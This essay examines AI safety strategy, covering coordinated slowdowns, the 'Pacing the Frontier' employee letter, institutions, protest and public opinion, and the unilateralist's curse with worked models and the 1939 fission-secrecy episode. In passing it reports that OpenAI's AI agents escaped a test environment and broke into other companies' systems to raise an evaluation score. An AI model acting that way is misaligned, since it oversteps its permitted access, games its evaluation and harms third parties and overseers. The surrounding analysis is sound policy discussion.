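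A careful estimate of marginal impact includes other people's reactions and can lead to the conclusions that critics want. One of Ngo's readers argued that companies will eventually fix the faults that customers and politicians notice, so a safety researcher who fixes them early may mostly speed up the product. Work on less visible dangers would add more. Marks thinks that one more safety-minded person on Anthropic's capabilities teams would have little influence, because the company already has many. Ngo accepts that people could in principle account for others' responses, but he doesn't trust himself, or almost anyone else in the field, to do it well.

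Ngo had already changed his approach to his own giving. In one year he directed about $460,000 in donations, $360,000 of it his own money, after selling some of his OpenAI shares. He had thought of himself as donating on behalf of the AI safety community, but then decided to back work that he was personally excited about, because he controlled only a tiny share of the community's money and had spent a long time developing unusual views. Looking back, he would have halved a $100,000 grant to Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, and given nothing to a public debate that had received about $25,000.

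This is hard to reconcile with his later advice to choose on behalf of many people, unless the choice is a policy that others could follow too. If every donor funded whatever the community as a whole ought to fund, they might all choose the same well-known projects. They would support a wider range of work by each funding what they understood best. This policy is also convenient for Ngo, who expected to spend most of his donation budget for the next year on assistants for his own research. But he published the list with his reasons, so other people can judge his taste.

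## Institutions and the public as the route to lower risk

Many critics of the field's individualism think the most important problem is getting rival AI companies to slow down together, which good individual judgement about jobs and donations can't do. A company or country that slows down alone will fall behind, so these critics want a binding arrangement that covers all the leading developers. That would need institutions with the authority to enforce it and a public willing to support them.

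Anthropic applied this reasoning to itself in June 2026. As Quartz (2026) reported, the company argued that a pause by a single lab would mainly change who leads the field. A credible slowdown would require several well-funded labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped too.

Some invented numbers show what enforcement adds. Two companies each choose whether to slow down or race, and the table gives the value of the result to the first company's leaders:

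| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 6 | 0 |
| Company races | 8 | 2 |

Racing is worth 2 more whatever the rival does, so both companies race and each gets 2 instead of the 6 it would get if neither raced. A regulator can change this by fining companies that race. Racing stops being worthwhile once the fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is more than 2. The fine must therefore exceed 4 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and 20 if they catch one in ten. If nobody can tell whether a company is racing, no fine will work, so any agreement depends on verification.

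### Safety as a permanent job for institutions

The AI researcher Stephen Casper thinks institutions would remain the main problem even if researchers learned to align AI very well. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), he starts from a future in which AI has transformed the world and humanity has survived. Either one small coalition controls the technology or it spreads. Casper considers a monopoly unlikely, since no country managed to dominate the world with nuclear weapons in the 1940s. But if the technology spreads, some developers will almost certainly be malicious or reckless, and a well-aligned system will do what they want. Alignment is therefore enough for safety only if the people in control are reliably responsible and no catastrophe arises from wider effects that nobody chose.

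Casper mainly compares AI to nuclear weapons. Engineers have more or less solved the "nuclear alignment" problem, since the weapons destroy cities when their owners want them to and otherwise stay in their silos. Nuclear war remains a danger because of how states behave. Casper wants the AI safety community to concentrate on government capacity, transparency, accountability and preparation for disasters. He also points out that it suits AI companies to describe the danger as a technical problem, because solving it could make them enormously rich and powerful.

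A commenter who works on alignment objected that the essay merges two questions. One is whether alignment is already easy enough that more research would waste time. The other is whether companies and governments will use the safety methods that exist. Some laboratories study dangerous viruses without adequate precautions, but the precautions were still worth inventing.

Casper replied that he was glad such precautions exist, but he objected to frontier companies and their allies giving alignment more attention than its usefulness justifies. He added that current alignment methods were more likely than not good enough already. That claim became harder to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems to get a better score on an evaluation.

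Casper's case for institutions doesn't depend on that claim. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that adequate safety methods will exist when people need them, and a 20 per cent chance that every important developer would then use them. The chance of both is 10 per cent. Doubling either figure doubles the result, and raising one achieves nothing if the other is zero. Whether the next person should work on methods or on institutions depends on which figure is easier to raise, and Casper doesn't estimate that.

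Another commenter doubted that the task would go on forever, because within a few decades systems far more capable than people may be running much of the world, and they might easily solve coordination problems that today's governments can't. Casper answered that people can use this kind of view to justify harmful actions. Even if the commenter is right, today's institutions will help decide who builds those systems and under what rules.

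### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint request for help in building such institutions. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Progress might then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, so society may need "the option to buy time". But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing all of them don't exist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop what is needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

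The AI workers described in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support them, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said that "they don't want a pause".

A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved on the first day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. There were 1,224 by the next day, and Willison gave the number as 1,324 a few days later. Among them were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces an estimate by Andrew Trask of the share of staff who had signed by the first evening, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

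| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

Google DeepMind's share is probably too high, because some of the Google signatories worked elsewhere in the company. About 96 per cent of the staff at these three companies hadn't signed, though some may not have heard of the letter. Support was much stronger among senior scientists. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously absent.

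OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Their endorsements made it safer for employees to sign, but also meant many of them were agreeing with their employers. One of Mowshowitz's readers thought employee letters work best against management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023. This letter was aimed at a government reluctant to share control of a military technology, and the physicists who petitioned against nuclear weapons had little influence. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found such letters very useful. Policymakers know they can't judge the technology for themselves, and a credible public statement helps them justify acting.

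### What many signatures add

A single employee who warns about AI may seem eccentric or disgruntled, but that is harder to say about more than a thousand people from fiercely competing companies.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose the leaders of each company in the table care so much about safety that racing ahead of a slower rival is worth only 5 to them, instead of 8. Each company now prefers to slow down if the other does, but would still race against a rival that races. If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is better when

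6*p* > 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be greater than two-thirds. Two companies could both want to slow down and race anyway, because neither is confident enough about the other. A public statement by the rival's chief scientist can supply some of that confidence. But if racing ahead is still worth 8, knowing more about the rival changes nothing, and only enforcement will help.

The 1,225th signature made the list less than a tenth of a per cent longer. An early signature can matter far more, because many people will sign only after others have. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this problem in 1978, using a riot as his example. If one of 100 colleagues will sign a letter alone, a second will sign once there is one name, a third once there are two, and so on, then all 100 will sign. But if the second person is slightly more cautious and waits for two names, the letter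 stops at one signature, even though the group's opinions have hardly changed.

Organisers can prevent this by collecting names privately and publishing them together, so that nobody has to go first. "Pacing the Frontier" had more than 1,100 names on its first day, so its organisers had probably done this. Reuters named two nonprofits that supported the effort, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI.

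Mowshowitz attributes much of the letter's success to its wording. It was a request for preparation, so people could sign without agreeing that the time to act had come. "Pace" sounded milder than "pause" or "stop", and the text left out explicit mention of extinction. The few people who made these choices probably contributed much more than any ordinary signatory. It is less clear how much they changed, because OpenAI had disclosed the break-in by its agents only a week earlier, and somebody else might soon have organised a similar letter.

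The mild wording also drew criticism from Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who called the letter "softpedaling". Its opening says that AI could help create a much better future but that this isn't guaranteed. Soares argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge's chance of collapsing was small or 90 per cent, the authorities would close it at once, and a joint statement that the bridge could improve commutes would impress nobody. He also doubted that security measures or oversight could contain machines that improve themselves, and he wanted the letter to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

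Soares was still glad that the letter existed. Mowshowitz preferred Soares's version of that sentence but thought the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures. That was a good reason to leave it out, since the letter was meant to show how widely AI researchers share a concern. But leaving it out also let officials agree with the letter without accepting that the danger might be extinction.

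### What happened afterwards

The idea of a coordinated slowdown spread quickly. About a week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) offered tentative proposals for US regulation. In September, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed the idea as a subject for talks between the two governments.

The largest change came on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei published an essay that day calling for slower development, and that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support within nine hours. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) list the international agreements Amodei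 proposed, from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; testing before release; a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves; and a limit on the overall pace of development.

No one can say how much of this was due to the letter. Huamani and Chan connect the September statements to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also signed the letter. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that another signatory, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had separately written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The new models and the break-in had alarmed people regardless of the letter. At most, the letter made it easier for the companies' leaders to agree in public.

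The government's response fell well short of the request. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor and set up board committees to read the audit reports. According to the text, it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

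A slowdown depends on outsiders knowing what is happening inside each company, and audits could help verify that. But the accord doesn't limit the pace of development, cover foreign developers or impose fines, so a company that expects to gain by racing would still race.

The companies also face legal trouble if they coordinate without the government. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports an antitrust suit alleging that the four companies agreed to slow down at the expense of paying subscribers. Amodei wants the government to give companies an antitrust waiver so they can coordinate. Altman said OpenAI needn't wait for one before working on safety. That is true of measures each company can take alone, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may legally agree on a pace.

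### Why seeking influence provokes resistance

Two years earlier, Richard Ngo had predicted that efforts like this would meet suspicion. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), he argued that the AI safety community tends to take actions that increase its own power. It raises a lot of money, places people in governments and companies, recruits talented students and tries to keep some research secret. Each of these can be a sensible way to reduce risk, and the people involved may not want power. But outsiders can't see their motives, only a small group gaining influence over an important technology. Societies have strong defences against that, including hostile press coverage and political opposition.

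An estimate of what one well-placed insider will achieve has to include the resistance they create. Suppose placing an adviser in a ministry improves policy by 10 units, but has a 20 per cent chance of causing a scandal that sets the whole field back by 60 units. The expected value is 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −2. The adviser's own work may look excellent throughout, because most of the harm falls on other people.

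Ngo's main remedy is legitimacy. He wants people to inform the public openly and support arrangements that stop anyone, including themselves, from gaining too much power. He also suggests caring less about whether officials already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent, since competent officials will take the danger seriously as the evidence improves. In a talk published as *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025), he argued that AI safety had entered a new period in which it needed to understand politics as well as technology.

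Some evidence suggests that outsiders react as he described. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, who named insularity as one of the community's biggest mistakes. One of them, Daniel Filan, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

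The proposals of September 2026 met the same reaction. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know the proposals were a bid to capture the regulator. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful labs in one country would be setting limits for everyone. Gomez competes with those labs, but his objection would still apply even if their motives were good. A public body that sets the limits, publishes its reasons and answers to voters would address this objection better than a private agreement.

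Gaining legitimacy can also be slow and uncertain. Altman was able to raise the need for a slowdown with White House officials because he already had access to them. Someone with that access shouldn't refuse to use it, but other people will trust the result more if the same argument also appears in public.

### Can campaigns move lawmakers and voters?

ControlAI, a British campaign group, has tried to persuade legislators directly. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), by its policy adviser Leticia García, describes meetings with more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI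 systems.

That is a lot of support for a small team to win in about a year. But there was no comparison group, and the lawmakers who accepted a meeting may already have been sympathetic. A politician also risks much less by backing a statement than by voting for a law their own government opposes.

Better evidence about protest comes from research on other causes. Madestam and colleagues, in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), studied the Tea Party rallies held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Places with large rallies might have been turning conservative anyway, so the researchers compared places that had similar chances of rain but differed in whether it rained that day. Rallies were larger where it stayed dry, and those places later had stronger local organisations, more Republican votes in 2010, and members of Congress who voted more conservatively. The researchers estimated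 that each additional protester added seven to 14 Republican votes.

A person deciding whether to join a rally would find it hard to see that effect, because it came mostly through what other people did afterwards. The Tea Party also had a major party ready to take up its demands. AI safety protests are much smaller. One outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

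Protesters' tactics matter as well as their numbers. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments in which participants learned about either moderate protests, such as marches, or extreme ones, such as blocking highways. In all six, people supported a movement less when its protesters used extreme tactics, and in five they also became less favourable to its cause. The experiments measured opinions soon after participants learned about the protests, so they can't show whether disruption helps over several years by keeping an issue in the news.

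American voters have already acted on one AI issue. On 3 November 2026, they sided against data centres in almost every local ballot measure on the subject. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 such measures in 10 states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

### When the public wants something else

The people who voted against data centres were mostly worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution. If a company builds in the next county instead, the residents have got what they wanted and AI development continues at almost the same pace. The votes could still affect existential risk by raising the cost of computing power, or by persuading politicians that restraining AI companies is popular. There are signs of the second effect. In September, 51 days before the midterm elections, Berkowitz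 listed the unpopularity of data centres among the pressures on the companies' leaders.

People who fear extinction and people who fear higher bills can support some of the same laws, but not all of them. According to Transformer, a 2025 poll found that existential risk ranked last among AI concerns in every demographic group. The commentator Anton Leicht worries that a popular movement would focus on data centres and child safety, and drop existential risk when it had to compromise. He thinks the field's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, answers that Congress will pass laws about AI anyway, and that whoever organises will shape them.

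McCoy is right that staying out of politics doesn't keep AI out of politics. Leicht worries about what a coalition would trade away, and campaigners can test that by looking at specific bills. A law requiring companies to report dangerous incidents helps with fraud, child safety and loss of control, while a moratorium on local construction helps much less with loss of control. People who join a coalition to reduce existential risk should therefore know in advance which demands they won't give up. A broad appeal can at least attract many supporters. A 2025 open letter called for a ban on superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and scientific agreement that it was safe, and the AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories.

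Party politics is a further danger. Guggenheim (2026) wrote in *AI & Tech Brief* in July that support for a moratorium on data centres was becoming mainstream among Democrats in Congress. If a moratorium becomes a Democratic cause, Republicans may oppose it for that reason alone, and a law that one party passes may not survive the next election. Local opposition to data centres has so far come from both parties, which gives campaigners a reason to avoid tying the issue to either.

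### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026, somebody attacked Altman's house in San Francisco at night, and police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on a public forum run by PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Many people outside the AI safety community cheered the attack on social media.

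Transformer suggests this may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad movement that could turn people's anger into political action. As evidence, it cites the climate movement, which has told the public for decades that the stakes are existential without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives.

The case doesn't fit that explanation very well. The suspect had already found a group that offered peaceful ways to act, but according to the charges against him, he was still willing to use violence. A larger movement might have given him more company or a better sense of progress, but it might also have reached more people like him. If a movement grows from 10,000 to 1 million people and each member becomes 90 per cent less likely to turn violent, the expected number of violent members still rises tenfold.

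That calculation assumes the movement frightens people who would otherwise have been calm. The reaction on social media suggests that many people were angry at AI executives for reasons unrelated to the AI safety community. If a movement mostly recruits people who are already angry and makes them less likely to turn violent, it reduces the overall danger. The climate comparison is some evidence for this, though oil companies differ from AI companies in many ways and nobody has measured how many attacks, if any, were prevented. A single attack isn't enough evidence to tell which account is right.

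Movements have a strong practical reason to discourage violence. Feinberg and colleagues found that even much milder tactics, such as blocking roads, made people less sympathetic to the movement using them. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips surfaced of him using violent language about AI labs. Sherman said he regretted the words. A movement that wants to grow has to accept people its founders didn't choose and be ready to remove some of them.

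### Are institutions too slow?

Even a popular and well-designed law may arrive too late. Amodei worried in another essay that early AI policy was "at least a year out of step" with the technology, and in September he thought AI agents might be able to take over the internet within as little as six months. If he is right about the speed, a campaign that needs five years to win a treaty won't help.

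Governments can move faster than this when they already have the legal power. In the two months before the letter, the Trump administration used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan notes that the administration did this with few published rules and little transparency. Companies and foreign governments might not trust a government that restrains companies without clear rules.

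Amodei argued that China sets another limit, because Chinese developers would overtake democracies that slowed down by more than their lead. If the lead is eight months, a ten-month delay puts China two months ahead. Lifland and colleagues reply that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and can steal American research. If China loses half a month of progress for every month the United States waits, the same eight-month lead would last for 16 months. Nobody knows the true ratio, but it greatly affects whether domestic rules are worth having before an international agreement.

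The short time available makes preparation more valuable. Legislators could pass a rule now that takes effect only when AI systems reach a specified level of ability, and inspectors could practise verification before anyone has to rely on it. People who disagree about how soon the danger will come can still support such a rule, much as the employees who signed the letter could agree to develop ways to slow AI down without agreeing on when to use them.

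## Why well-meaning people acting alone act too often

Until there are binding rules for a dangerous technology, a single laboratory or researcher can often take a step that affects everyone else. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that people will take such steps too often even if nobody is selfish or racing a rival. The unilateralist's curse arises when several people share an aim, each judges separately whether an act would serve it, and any one of them can carry it out, so the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

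In one of their hypothetical cases, twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks spraying would do more good than harm, so it sprays and the planet cools. In a real case, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 a grazier called Thomas Austin did. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

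In Sempere's example, the ten people who publish GPT-2 know that releasing it is harmful, but each excuses doing so because others will publish it anyway. In the unilateralist's curse, those who act need no such excuse because they sincerely believe they are helping. The curse can therefore lead to what Richard Ngo calls pessimization, bringing about the opposite of one's stated goal.

### How the most optimistic judgement wins

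Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. If bidders estimate the value of an item separately, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it and will pay too much.

In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each of *N* people estimates the value of an act, and each estimate is the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A person acts if their estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1, so that the act is harmful. A person will wrongly favour it only if their error is greater than 1, which has a probability of 16 per cent. The chance that at least one person acts is

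1 − (1 − 0.16)^*N*.

The harmful act happens 16 per cent of the time with one person, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten. Each individual's judgement is no worse in the larger groups, but the most optimistic of five people overestimates the value by 1.16 on average, and the most optimistic of ten by 1.54. The highest estimate gets less accurate as the group grows, even though the average of all the estimates gets more accurate.

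When everyone has to agree, the bias is reversed and groups act too rarely. Suppose an act has a value of +1 and any one of five people can block it. Each has an 84 per cent chance of correctly supporting it, so it goes ahead only 0.84⁵ = 42 per cent of the time. Treaties that every signatory must ratify have this weakness, and so does the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

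People's errors are rarely independent, because people read the same research and talk to each other. An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) acknowledged this but didn't calculate the effect. If half of the variance in each person's error is shared by the whole group, the harmful act happens 41 per cent of the time with five people and 54 per cent with ten. If they all make the same error, the figure is 16 per cent however many there are. So the curse is weaker among people who think alike. But a shared bias towards optimism would make the harmful act more likely. If all five people overestimate the value by an extra half a unit, it happens 84 per cent of the time.

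### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". It asks people who could act or block an act alone to become less willing to do so, by enough to remove the group's expected bias. They can do this in several ways, which give very different results in the model with five people:

| Who decides | Harmful act (−1) goes ahead | Good act (+1) goes ahead | Harmful act goes ahead if half the error is shared |
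|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can act alone | 58% | over 99.9% | 41% |
| One person chosen in advance | 16% | 84% | 16% |
| A majority | 3% | 97% | 11% |
| The average of all five estimates | 1% | 99% | 10% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% | 1% |

Pooling everyone's information works best overall, but people need to know who else could act and be able to talk to them. Pooling information can also be self-defeating. For example, virologists who want outside advice on whether to publish a dangerous method may have to reveal it to the people they consult. People may still disagree after a full discussion.

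A vote settles the matter without requiring agreement, provided that the losers respect the result. It helps less when the voters share errors, because five people who have all read the same misleading paper are hardly better judges than one. Deciding who should vote is also hard. If only those able to act can vote, the vote excludes people who decided long ago that the act was a bad idea and never acquired the means. Everyone affected could also have a claim to vote. If one of five countries would go ahead whatever the result, the other four might reasonably exclude it.

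People who can't communicate can still imagine a vote and act only if they think a majority would approve. This helps even if they guess badly, as long as the most enthusiastic people realise that they are unusually enthusiastic.

Deferring to a law, an institution or a chosen person is easier, and it lets people keep their own opinions. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, but nobody would accept it and the tallest person may have poor judgement. National laws work well within a country but can recreate the problem between countries, since the most permissive government decides for the world. Where no suitable institution exists, people can create one. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms,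 until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines.

### Discounting one's own estimate

A person with nobody to consult can ask what would have to be true for their choice to matter. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay that applies game theory to the problem, imagines scientists deciding whether to publish a risky paper. Suppose there are five, each with a 75 per cent chance of judging correctly, and that before they look into it the paper is equally likely to be good or bad. One of them thinks it is good. If any of the others will publish, this scientist's choice changes nothing. It matters only if the other four all think the paper is bad, and in that case the chance that it is good is

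1 ÷ (1 + 3³) = 1/28, or about 4 per cent.

The scientist should therefore stay silent, without having heard a word from the others.

But the others can reason in the same way. If everyone will stay silent whatever they think, their silence is no evidence about the paper's quality, and the scientist should trust their own judgement after all. In one stable solution that treats all the scientists alike, each person who likes the paper publishes it with some probability, and anyone who dislikes it stays silent. With 15 scientists, that probability is about 15 per cent. A bad paper then appears 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if they all follow their first impressions. If they talked to each other and took a majority vote, this would fall to 2 per cent.

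When people have a numerical estimate of an act's value, they can instead require a higher estimate before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the values of possible acts are themselves spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each of two people should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on one above 1. For four people, this cuts the chance of a harmful act of value −1 from 50 to 9 per cent, while a good act of value +1 still happens 94 per cent of the time. People seldom know how many others could act or how large their own errors tend to be, but they can still demand a larger expected benefit when more people could have acted.

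### What people do in experiments

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments, with 1,518 participants, that tested whether people allow for the curse, and three supplementary studies with another 847. Some experiments gave scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges. In others, members of the public played economic games. Everyone who could trigger an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it.

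People usually acted too often. Many would trigger an event that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. People also sometimes held back from acts that looked worthwhile, because they didn't want to be solely responsible if things went badly. This fear of responsibility reduced excessive action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

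In one of the games, one of two boxes contained a reward. The group opened box A unless at least one member chose box B. Each player received a private clue pointing to one of the boxes, with a stated chance of being right, and had to decide how reliable a clue must be before they would choose B. Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of this game, approximates the players' thresholds and the best possible ones. For a reward of one cent, players in a group of three required a clue about 76 per cent reliable, when the best threshold was about 75 per cent. In a group of 40, the best threshold was about 96 per cent, but players required only about 77 per cent. A reward of a dollar raised their thresholds by about four percentage points, which made groups of three slightly too cautious and left groups of 40 far too bold.

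Under the simulation's rules, if all 40 players act on clues that are at least 77 per cent reliable, they wrongly open box B about 90 per cent of the time when the reward is in A. If they require 97 per cent reliability, that error rate falls to about 5 per cent, and they still open B about 96 per cent of the time when it holds the reward. Players seem to have considered whether their own clue was good enough, but given little thought to how many others were doing the same.

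A game with a known number of players and exact probabilities is far simpler than a decision about dangerous research. The scenario studies are closer to real decisions, but when a career or reputation depends on the choice, a doctor or an AI researcher may not act as they said they would.

### The attempt to keep nuclear fission secret

Physicists faced such a decision in early 1939. They had just learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might follow, and possibly a bomb. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used letters, telegrams and interviews to reconstruct what they did.

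Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted laboratories outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" By mid-March both men had found that fission releases about two neutrons, and German troops had occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. After a long argument with Szilard and Edward Teller, Fermi still thought publishing was basic to scientific morality. But he agreed to go along with the majority and arranged for the journal *Physical Review* to hold back their papers.

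Szilard was about to cable Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris when he heard that it had just published its finding that fission releases neutrons. He argued that the exact number of neutrons was still worth hiding. His friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that journals receive papers as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but delay printing them while cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark exchanged manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr agreed to take part, though he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, and a rival group in Washington said it would cooperate. Joliot replied that he would publish. On 22 April 1939, *Nature* printed his team's estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission, and the Columbia group released its papers too. According to Weart, the French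 result led physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and may have done the same in the Soviet Union.

Much of this fits the model. The scientists on both sides of the Atlantic feared Hitler, and any laboratory could end the secrecy alone. The scientists at the laboratory that ended it thought a bomb was many years away. Fermi thought so too, but he had accepted a vote for secrecy.

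The French had other reasons to publish, though. They doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and if a competitor published first, they might lose both the credit and the funding for their work on nuclear power. That made it partly a collective action problem, in which each laboratory could gain by publishing first. A news release also misled them by suggesting that the Americans had already published the main discovery. Szilard had written to Joliot in February that a cable might follow, but a letter from Fermi two days later didn't mention secrecy, and no cable came for weeks. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it. Better communication could have helped more than greater humility about their own estimates.

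A second attempt at secrecy succeeded in 1940. George Pegram, the senior physicist Fermi and Szilard had taken their dispute to, asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. Fermi thought secrecy was absurd but did not publish the result. German scientists later reached the wrong conclusion about carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. In June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without government involvement.

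By then France was falling, which made secrecy much easier to defend. Breit's plan also relied less on each author's judgement, because a few editors could stop a paper. It promised authors recognition once their work could appear. Even so, the plan had nearly failed. Just before it took effect, two physicists at Berkeley, not noticing the connection with fission, published the first step towards making plutonium.

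Ord (2022) warns against using the history of the atomic bomb as a guide to later technologies, since even the same events might have turned out differently. Physicists in 1939 also had only a few laboratories to persuade.

### Does history favour people who act alone?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Mavericks and dissidents brought about much progress that their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. In the 2013 draft, Bostrom and colleagues added that the principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they called "embarrassing".

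They reply that people remember the dissidents who turned out to be right, and that Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included the public. The second reply is reasonable, but it weakens the principle, because someone who wants to act can often think of an electorate that would approve. An employee deciding whether to speak out from inside an AI company has the same difficulty, since the colleagues who know most may also have the most to lose.

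Their best reply is that the curse may have offset a bias against acting. Suppose five people are so afraid of punishment or ridicule that each acts only if they estimate the act's value at more than 1.5. If any of them can act alone, a good act of value +1 happens 84 per cent of the time and a harmful one of value −1 only 3 per cent of the time. If a majority must agree, the good act happens 17 per cent of the time. For people this timid, the principle of conformity would do more harm than good. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that this bias has weakened in science, which now rewards originality and being first.

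*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a blog post, argues that the bias is still strong. Dissenters can miss out on acclaim, funding and promotions, and finding a better way of doing anything is already hard. According to the post, there is little need for a general warning against acting alone, because people already understand the danger in areas such as weapons technology. It lists Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman among people whose unilateral action did great good.

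Most of these people weren't in the situation the model describes. Schindler and Tubman defied people with opposite aims, whereas the curse concerns people who share an aim. Petrov was the only duty officer, so he wasn't the most optimistic of several people free to make the same choice. The examples are good evidence against obedience in general, but they provide little evidence about whether one of ten friendly laboratories should publish something the other nine have decided to withhold.

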